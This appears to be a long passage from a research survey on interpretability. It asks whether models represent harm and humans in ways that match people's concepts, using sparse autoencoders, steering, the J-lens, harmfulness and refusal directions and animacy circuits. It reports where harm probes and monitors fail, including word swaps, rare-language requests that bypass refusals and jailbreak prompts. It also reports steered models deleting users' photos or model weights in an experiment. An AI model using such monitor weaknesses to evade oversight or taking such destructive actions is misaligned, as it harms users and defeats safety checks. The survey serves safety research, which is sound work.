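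The penalty on active features can produce a dictionary that differs from the network's own concepts. Suppose the network represents a visitor as $p$ and a worker as $p + u$, where $p$ and $u$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary with the elements $p$ and $u$ rebuilds both exactly, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for a visitor and $2\lambda$ for a worker. A dictionary with the elements $p$ and $p + u$ also rebuilds both exactly, but the penalty is only $\lambda$ for each. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which $p$, the feature that looks like "person", is inactive on every worker.

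Chanin and colleagues found this effect in language models and named it feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In one case, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "s" stayed inactive on "short" because a feature specific to that word had taken over its role. A related problem is feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger dictionary. In either case, a designer who penalised harm to whatever activated one "person" feature could miss some people.

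A concept may also have no dictionary element. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the reconstruction error favours frequent topics. Injuries are rare in warehouse footage, so they would be less likely to get an element. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that an autoencoder's list of features may be incomplete. Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

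### Steering as a causal check

Steering tests whether a candidate direction affects what the model does. The researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha w$ as the model runs and observes the output. With an autoencoder, the researcher can set one feature to a chosen value, decode the edited feature values and add back the original error $x - \hat{x}$, which preserves the parts of the activation the autoencoder missed. If the model starts to write about baseball when the researcher raises the "baseball" feature, the feature has a causal effect on the output.

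A direction that detects a concept well can be a poor one for steering. In the three-dimensional example, the probe's direction can be written as

$$(1, 0, -0.75) = 1.5625\,p - 0.9375\,v.$$

Adding this direction to an activation adds the representation of a person and removes most of the representation of a vest. This is also why Jørgensen and Hansen take a feature's direction from the decoder, which has to reconstruct activations, rather than from the encoder, which only has to distinguish them.

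Steering has side effects when concepts overlap. Adding the vest vector to an activation raises the projection onto $p$ by 0.6, so the network may respond as if a person had appeared. Large values of $\alpha$ can also push the activation outside the range that occurred in training. Successful steering shows that the network responds to a direction, but the network may not normally rely on that direction. To test whether it does, researchers have to remove or swap the concept where it occurs naturally. The theory of causal abstraction makes such tests precise.

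### How the methods compare

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two Gemma-2 models and 500 concepts. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept. The detection test included passages that used a related word in a different sense. Its measure was AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, fluency and how well it followed the instruction. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

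| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not tested |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' low detection score partly to poor descriptions. Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which supports this explanation, but it did not improve steering. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, as the three-dimensional example would suggest. For every method, larger values of $\alpha$ made the model worse at following instructions.

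A classifier using only word counts, with no access to the model's internals, scored within 0.03 of the best method, so most of these concepts must have been recognisable from vocabulary alone. This is a reason for caution about the whole detection test, because an injury that a plan would cause may not involve any particular words.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve classification when good alternatives are already available. They used 113 classification tasks and five standard methods, including logistic regression, the linear probe described above. To build an SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With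 plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also did not help on average when examples were few, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

SAE probes also did worse than ordinary probes when the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, which is where a readout for harm would matter most. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" after a change of language. Of the SAE probe's eight features, one was active on mentions of living rooms and another on materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024.

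Jørgensen and Hansen challenge the steering result. They matched features to Stack Exchange tags, and on several forums SAE steering scored below prompting but close to what Wu and colleagues report for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Features selected only for their correlation with a tag, without the filter for an effect on the output, steered the model towards the tag's topic about as well. However, the test covered only tags with a good match in the dictionary, so it shows that some features steer well, but not whether one exists for the concept a designer needs.

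Findings from image models are similar. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering these models, notes that autoencoder features should in theory give cleaner directions than linear probes, but that the evidence often contradicts this. For a concept like injury, which a designer can name and illustrate, a probe or a difference of means is the better starting point. Researchers have used such methods to locate a direction for harmfulness in language models. Autoencoders remain useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

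### Hierarchies and curves

A goal about people should cover workers, visitors and children, so it matters how a network arranges a category and its members. Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (2024) give a theory of this in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the space in which a language model compares its final activation with a vector for each possible next word. They start from the premise that changing "mammal" to "bird" should not affect the odds of "animal" against "plant". From this they show that, after a suitable rescaling of the space, the vector for "animal" must be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

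For example, the vectors could be $(2, 0, 0)$ for "animal", $(2, 1, 0)$ for "mammal" and $(2, -1, 0)$ for "bird" (the numbers are invented). All three have the same projection onto the animal vector. The theory also predicts that the vectors for the values of a category form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts words by kind, and found the predicted pattern in Gemma and Llama 3.

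If "person" and "worker" are related in this way, a penalty attached to the person direction applies fully to workers. But random directions in thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. A convincing test has to show that real hierarchies fit better than shuffled ones. The theory also concerns the choice of the next word, and earlier layers may arrange concepts differently.

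Models represent some concepts in more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that language models place the days of the week around one circle and the months around another. The models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. To move two days forward, an activation has to rotate by about 103 degrees. Adding the same vector cannot produce this rotation for every day, so ordinary steering would fail. A researcher who had found the plane of the circle could still read the day from two coordinates.

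Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line to decide when to start a new one. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes how the model stores this count along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Each autoencoder feature covers one stretch of the curve, so the autoencoder splits a single variable across many features. A network could plausibly store a continuous quantity, such as the distance between a forklift and a worker, in a similar way.

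### The verbalizable workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This method defines a concept's direction by its effect on the words a model produces. The direction for "spider" is the one that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to write "spider", immediately or later. The method requires neither labelled examples nor a trained dictionary.

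They take an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at that token and every later one. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian. Averaging it over tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

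The model already has a matrix $W_U$ that turns a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies it to $J_\ell h_\ell$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words, and the row of $W_U J_\ell$ for a given token is its concept direction. Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt would mix the model's general readiness to say a word with the use it makes of the concept in that prompt. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$. It gives similar results in the last few layers but becomes less reliable in earlier ones.

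At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few such directions with positive weights. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. They also made concept vectors by a version of difference of means. For each concept, they took the activation that follows "Tell me about" and the concept's name, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept vector lay in the J-space.

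To test whether this small part matters, they exchanged one concept for another. For a source concept with lens vector $v_s$ and a target with lens vector $v_t$, they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, read off the coordinates $c = V^{\dagger}h$ and swapped them:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c).$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the amounts of the two vectors that together best approximate $h$. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant" becomes one with 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider", and everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but after the swap its most likely answer was "6". Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this one, the swap produced the answer for the new concept in 54%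 of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model appears to identify the animal first and then look up how many legs it has. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the spider vector had worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

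A second experiment started from directions found without the lens. For each intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each resulting direction into its J-space part, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, and swapping the remainders changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainders but held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, the answer changed in 6%. Most of what an averaging method finds may therefore be information that the model doesn't use for this kind of reasoning.

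A model can use the same lens vector to answer different questions. After one swap of "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries. They worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model does simple arithmetic outside the J-space or because its number concepts don't correspond to single tokens.

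The most important result for a planner is that a concept can appear in the lens readout without affecting how the model performs a task. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot an inserted French sentence. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed the French sentence. Similarly, finding "injury" in a forklift agent's readout would not prove that the concept affects the route. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

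Anthropic ran most of these experiments on its own models, although *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model. The lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and "crushed foot" presumably would too. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues add that the readout lists concepts without the relations between them. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) have since tested, in *A Bag of Concepts?*, whether the J-space records who does what to whom.

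## How language models represent harm

Most research on harm as an internal concept uses chat models, because developers train them to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Researchers therefore have large labelled collections of both kinds of request. The training also correlates harm with refusal, and this kind of correlation makes difference of means unreliable. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request, a direction that separates the two groups could represent either harm or the upcoming refusal.

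### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the representation of harmfulness from that of refusal in three open chat models of seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a template whose closing tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Zhao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last closing token, which ends the prompt. Attention can bring information about the entire request to either position, but they suspected that a refusal forms only once the model has processed the closing tokens.

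At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored any new activation $h$ by its similarity to the two averages:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}).$$

The most informative requests are those that a model handles wrongly. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a term from financial trading. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for harmless requests that a model refused were mostly closer to the average for harmless requests, and those for harmful requests that it answered were closer to the average for harmful ones. At the last token of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and the activations were grouped by whether the model refused the request. Among the positions from just before the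 end of the instruction to the end of the prompt, the last token of the instruction was the only one where the activations separated both kinds of error by harmfulness in all three models.

Subtracting one average from the other gave a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama 2, the cosine between them averaged only about 0.1. Adding either one to a harmless request could make a model refuse it. On Llama 3, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in 94% of cases and the refusal direction in 100%. The harmfulness direction caused refusals much less often on the other two models. This experiment can't distinguish the two concepts, because a model that represented a request as harmful would also refuse it.

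Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a reply-inversion test. They followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding a direction should produce "Certainly" if the direction represents harmfulness and "No" if it represents refusal.

| Change to a harmless request | Reply to the request alone | Reply when the question follows |
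|---|---|---|
| None | Answers it | "No" |
| Add the harmfulness direction | Refuses, at rates that vary by model | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Add the refusal direction | Usually refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

A probe's accuracy alone could not have shown this, because harm and refusal coincide in most examples. In the inversion test, the two explanations predict different words. However, the interventions were not perfectly matched, because the refusal direction had little effect when Zhao and colleagues added it only to the instruction, so they added it to every input token. They also had to adapt the wording of the question to each model. They call the result an existence proof, and it may not hold for larger models.

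The separation between harmfulness and refusal also helps explain some safety failures. In some cases where a model answered a harmful request it would normally refuse, its refusal score had fallen while its harmfulness score stayed high.

### Kinds of harm

A single direction may be too coarse for a concept that covers both fraud and physical injury. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction for each category in a dataset of harmful requests. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. The researchers then tried to change the model's answer to "No" on requests about hate, harassment and violence by subtracting different harmfulness directions. Subtracting either that category's own direction or the one for adult content worked in every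 case. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning worked in 32% of cases, and subtracting the average direction over all categories worked in 52%.

The ability to write harmful text is organised differently. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for it in a network's weights, the fixed numbers that training has set. For each weight $W$ they computed

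$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes $L$ by roughly $-I(W)$. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it raises $L$ by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the most strongly negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

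Orgad and colleagues made harmful answers much rarer by removing only about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. This worked even in models that could no longer refuse, while removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect. Most other abilities survived, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing weights selected using only answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

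The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. Producing harmful text and judging it therefore depend on largely different weights, so a model could use a shared mechanism to produce harmful text and category-specific directions to judge it. Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights they removed are necessary for producing harmful text, but not that they are sufficient, since a model left with only those weights stops working altogether.

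This separation was much clearer in safety-trained models. Across successive training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the separation extended beyond refusal only from the stage when the model learned to prefer one of two answers. A world model trained only to predict warehouse footage might have no such mechanism.

### Harm readouts as detectors

Zhao and colleagues also turned their harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers and classifies a request as harmful if the result is positive. Computing the reference averages takes only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. Each cell below gives Latent Guard's accuracy in per cent, followed by Llama Guard's.

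| Model that supplies the activations | Harmless requests it had refused | Harmful requests it had answered | Violent texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset | The same texts, after adding examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0 / 84.4 | 93.9 / 45.5 | 79.8 / 75.5 | 82.9 / 75.5 |
| Llama 3 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 40.4 / 75.5 | 86.2 / 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 91.6 / 50.0 | 54.6 / 59.4 | 37.2 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 75.5 |

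Most of the moderation texts are not clear instructions, unlike the examples used to compute Latent Guard's averages. On Llama 3 and Qwen2, the detector missed most of the violent texts until Zhao and colleagues added a small number of harmful examples from the same domain. The Llama 2 version seems to do well without these examples, but on a different dataset of real user messages, it classified only 35.3% of the safe ones as safe. It may be flagging most unfamiliar text.

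*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such failures. Probes trained on the last-layer activations of seven models were over 98% accurate on requests from the training datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on two unseen sets of harmful requests. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these new requests as harmless. On two of the datasets, rephrasing the harmless versions raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

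This is strong evidence about what the probes learned but weaker evidence about what the models represent. The harmful and harmless training requests differed in phrasing as well as content, so a probe could tell them apart without detecting harm. Zhao and colleagues took some of their harmless examples from a dataset of innocent requests that contain alarming words, which may be why Latent Guard handled such requests better.

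A readout also depends on the layer it comes from. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) used social media posts about self-harm to train a probe at every layer of four small models. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.92–0.97 on one dataset but only 0.70–0.82 on another, which contained more figurative language. Accuracy peaked at or near the last layer. They also computed a difference-of-means direction at each layer. Directions from neighbouring layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, compared with 0.14 to 0.38 for directions from the first and last thirds of a network. Early and late directions are therefore roughly 70 to 80 degrees apart, so one found in an early layer would be a poor readout in a late one. Latent Guard avoids this problem by computing new averages at every layer. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros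 did no steering, so their results don't show which of these directions a model uses.

Even a good readout of harm from a model's internals may be less useful than reading its output. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four kinds of probe with two language models that monitor text, all judging complete answers from Qwen2.5-32B. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.965–0.982 and the text monitors 0.995–0.996. With thresholds meant to allow false alarms on 1% of safe answers, the best probe and the fine-tuned text monitor both caught 92.8% of harmful answers, but the probe wrongly flagged 6.8% of safe answers and the text monitor 0.2%.

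Probes need much less computation to run, because the model has already computed the activations, and they can flag a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. A probe that used a rolling score caught 91% of harmful answers in progress and wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones. The fine-tuned text monitor caught only 58% in this setting, while a monitor designed for this setting caught 95% and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe answers.

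Guan and colleagues also tested whether a model's internals can help control its behaviour. Training a model on pairs of better and worse answers reduced harmful compliance more than any of three steering methods, but later training on unrelated harmless data undid much of the gain. Blocking answers whenever a probe was triggered restored most of it. Harmful compliance fell from 50% to 4.2% on prompts designed to get past the refusals of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

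All of these monitors assess harm that appears in the text. A forklift's route is a list of positions, so a text monitor would not flag it even if following it would injure someone. Internal readouts could be more useful in such cases, but only if the model predicts the injury.

### Harm across languages

If a model has a general concept of harm, the same readout should work in any language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, but 43.9% in ones that are rare there, such as Khmer and Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues favour the explanation that the models still represent the harm in the rare languages but answer anyway. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) supports this for most languages but found that the representation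 breaks down in the rarest.

| | Aziz and colleagues | Ifebi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 23 | 18 |
| Models | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 8B |
| Readout | One direction from ten common languages | A separate probe for each language |
| Layers | One middle layer per model | All layers |
| Harmless examples | A separate collection of harmless requests | A harmless twin of each harmful request, with the same structure |
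| Result in rare languages | Separation far above chance in every language, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most | Yoruba and Zulu near chance in late layers |

Both studies include Yoruba and they share two models, so the disagreement is real. The choice of layer probably explains part of it, since information present in the middle of a network can fade in later layers. The harmless examples probably matter too. Each pair in *Minionese* has the same sentence structure, for example a letter "inciting violence" and one "encouraging peace", so a probe can't use the phrasing that misled the probes of Wang and colleagues. Probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 in the more common languages, which suggests that those models encode more than the form of a request. The direction used by Aziz and colleagues may work in Yoruba partly because of phrasing. However, Ifebi and colleagues translated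 their prompts by machine, and a poor translation can remove the difference between a harmful request and its harmless counterpart.

They also report that the subspaces their probes use in the rarest languages are nearly perpendicular to the English one. This need not contradict the finding that a direction transfers, because probes trained on a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions can point in different directions while detecting the same thing.

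Harmful requests in rare languages generally scored lower along the direction derived from common languages, so a fixed threshold missed more of them. Aziz and colleagues reset the threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, then added the direction whenever a request scored above the threshold. The average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. The readout had missed 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered. It had detected 68% of those that Qwen still answered, which means Qwen answered them even with the direction added. These failures need different repairs in a planner, because the first is a failure to detect harm and the second is a failure to act on it.

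### A harmful request and a harmed person

Most of these datasets label requests by whether a model ought to refuse them. The warehouse operator cares instead about whether an event leaves a person worse off. A request for help forging an invoice counts as harmful even before anyone has lost money. The sentence "A pallet fell on the driver's foot" describes harm to a person but contains no request. "Take the shortest route to the loading bay" counts as a harmless request, but following it could kill the worker in aisle 7.

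The inversion question that Zhao and colleagues used is closer to the operator's concern because it is about possible consequences. But steering had similar effects when they instead asked whether the prompt encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards, so their harmfulness direction could represent general disapproval. Some of the categories in their data, such as political campaigning and adult content, don't necessarily leave anyone worse off.

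*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced data that fit the second concept better, because the labels depend on how things go for somebody and no request is involved. Workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers discarded sets that caused substantial disagreement. The workers judged from the viewpoint of a typical person in the United States. A model then had to assign each scenario $s$ a number $U(s)$ so that $U(s_1) > U(s_2)$ whenever people considered $s_1$ more pleasant.

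*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) tested whether models learn this ordering without being taught it. The researchers prompted language models with the scenarios and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. This method uses no labels, so they then fitted a small classifier to determine which end of a direction meant a better outcome. In some models, the first direction alone ranked the pairs almost as well as BERT-large, an older language model trained on the full dataset, which ranked 74.6% of pairs correctly. Guessing would give 50%. Wellbeing therefore accounts for much of the variation between such scenarios in these models. The study found a correlation but did not test whether the models use the direction.

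In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) compared sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain with five kinds of control, including fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. In all 25 open models they tested, a difference-of-means direction separated pain from the controls. Sentences about injuries in which the person feels nothing scored well below painful ones but above all the other controls, so the direction mostly represents felt pain and only slightly injury. A penalty based on this direction could underestimate the harm to a worker whom the forklift knocked unconscious.

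The direction also depends on who is in pain. It separated painful from painless sentences about a third person with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, but the scores were weaker than for sentences in the first person. In conversations, it became active when someone directed harm at the model, but not when the user was suffering. Directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. This supports the hypothesis of Tagliabue and colleagues, who were looking for a representation of pain as the model's own. A warehouse agent, however, has to represent pain in other people.

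Activating this direction doesn't make a model more careful either. In one experiment, Tagliabue and colleagues let Qwen 2.5 models press buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own. Unsteered models pressed them in at most 5% of trials, while models steered with the pain direction or fine-tuned pressed them in 51% to 94%. The researchers think the direction disrupts the models' avoidance of harm.

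These studies leave open whether a harmfulness direction learned from requests responds to an injury that nobody requested. They also use descriptions of events, whereas a planner has to recognise harm in its own predictions by comparing them with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers could test this more directly by giving a warehouse agent the same order twice, once with a worker behind the pallets and once with an empty aisle. They could then look for a direction along which the agent's activations differ between the two runs, and check whether removing it changes the route.

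## Whether a model's concept of a human matches ours

An instruction not to harm humans protects only those whom the agent's model represents as human. If that category is narrower than the operator's, the agent can injure someone without detecting a violation. A wider category can make the agent stop unnecessarily, as when an automated forklift stops for a mannequin.

### What the concept has to cover

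To match ours, a model's concept of a human has to cover a warehouse worker whether the agent sees her in an image, reads her name on a shift list or infers that she is behind the pallets. It also has to support counting. If a variable records only whether people are present, it has the same value for one worker and for fifty, so a penalty attached to it gives the planner no reason to prefer a route that endangers one worker over a route that endangers fifty. The concept also has to include people who can't be identified yet. For example, a forklift that cracks a rack today may injure someone who works beneath it next year, and the company may not have hired that person yet.

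People who agree about all of these cases disagree about others:

- Fictional characters. A reader follows a character's injuries much as she follows real ones, but few people think a novelist harms anyone by killing a character off.
- The dead. Many people object to mistreating a corpse, but they disagree about whether the person who died can still be harmed.
- Embryos. Laws and moral traditions differ on whether an embryo is a person, and on when it becomes one.
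- Simulated people. If a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person counted as a person, an agent that predicted a collision in enough detail would already have hurt someone.

### Animacy in language models

Linguists use the term animacy for whether something is alive, sentient or capable of intentional action. Animacy comes in degrees, with humans above animals and animals above objects, and a speaker may treat her own dog as more animate than a stranger's. English seldom marks animacy directly, but animacy affects which words fit together, which is why "the storm inspected the bridge" sounds odd.

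Early language models already encoded whether a name referred to a person. *Asking without Telling* (2020) trained classifiers on the activations of two such models, BERT and ELMo, and made each classifier sort its inputs into unlabelled subclasses before answering a yes-or-no question. Some of the subclasses corresponded to this distinction.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network that distinguish animate from inanimate things. They gave four small open models pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". For each sentence, they took the model's average score for over 400 nouns for people, such as "farmer" and "detective", and subtracted its average score for a similar number of inanimate nouns. A model succeeded on this pair if the result was positive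 for "examined" and negative for "blinded". The models succeeded on 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

They used pairs on which a model succeeded to search for a circuit, a set of connections between components that accounts for the behaviour. They ran the model on the "blinded" sentence but replaced the values carried by the chosen connections with those from the "examined" run. If the scores were 2 for "examined" and −1 for "blinded", raising the second to 1.55 would restore 85% of the difference. The smallest circuits that reached 85% contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 and 7% to 13% in the other models. Removing only the 20 most important connections destroyed most of the effect, while removing random ones did not.

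Punzo and colleagues then tested each circuit on new sentences, on names in place of common nouns, and on both together. Each cell shows the accuracy of the full model and then of the circuit alone, in per cent.

| Model | New sentences | Names as answers | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85 / 95 | 100 / 69 | 86 / 5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92 / 70 | 100 / 83 | 84 / 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89 / 91 | 100 / 89 | 94 / 17 |
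| Qwen 3 4B | 84 / 33 | 100 / 79 | 94 / 52 |

With both changes, the full models still did well but the circuits failed, so other parts of the network must also handle animacy. A designer who attached a penalty to such a circuit might protect "the farmer" in familiar sentences but miss a farmer mentioned by name in an unfamiliar report.

*When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) showed that animacy also depends on context. The researchers gave language models stories in which an object behaves like a person, such as one where a nurse consoles an oar that has been in a boating accident. They measured surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the next word. "Oar" was far more surprising than "sailor" at its first mention, but by the third the gap had almost closed. In an earlier experiment, people's brain responses to the two words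 had become indistinguishable by that point. Among the models, only the largest adapted as completely.

Repetition alone could make a word less surprising, so a second test ended the story with a new word. After a story about a diamond that tells stories and likes to sing, the models assigned a higher probability to "foolish" than to "valuable" as a description of it, and large models did this in over 90% of stories. The models therefore associate animacy with the individual in the story as well as with the word, and can update it for that individual. This should help with a worker known only by name. But a harm penalty based on animacy alone would also apply to the injured oar, so the agent would need another way to distinguish real people from fictional ones.

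### Individuals, users and the model itself

Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. They found single units that respond to photographs and drawings of a specific person and to that person's written name. One unit responds to the fictional character Spider-Man, but also to photographs of spiders and to the word "spider", so its activity is poor evidence that a person is present.

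Chat models also represent the person they are talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Changing the activations along related directions changed the model's replies, so the model was using what it had inferred about someone it could not observe. The forklift agent would have to do the same for the worker behind the pallets, but without any messages from her.

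Researchers have tested the distinction between the model and a human more narrowly. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that this chat model could tell its own writing from people's. They also found a direction that made it claim or deny having written a text. Authorship is only one difference between an AI system and a human. The pain direction described earlier suggests another, since it became active when someone mistreated the model but not when the user was suffering.

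This evidence is weaker than the evidence on harm, because the experiments on harmful requests directly tested whether a model judges something to be harmful. The experiments on the concept of a human concern word choice, identity, demographics and authorship, and none tested whether a model counts something as a human being who can be hurt.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

There are also theoretical reasons to expect a match. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds will tend to form them. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an AXRP podcast interview, he distinguishes abstraction from modularity. Abstraction is mainly about the structure of the world, in which some chunks interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with the rest. Modularity is about how a system is organised inside. Under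 the hypothesis, natural selection and gradient descent should both produce systems whose internal organisation reflects the structure outside.

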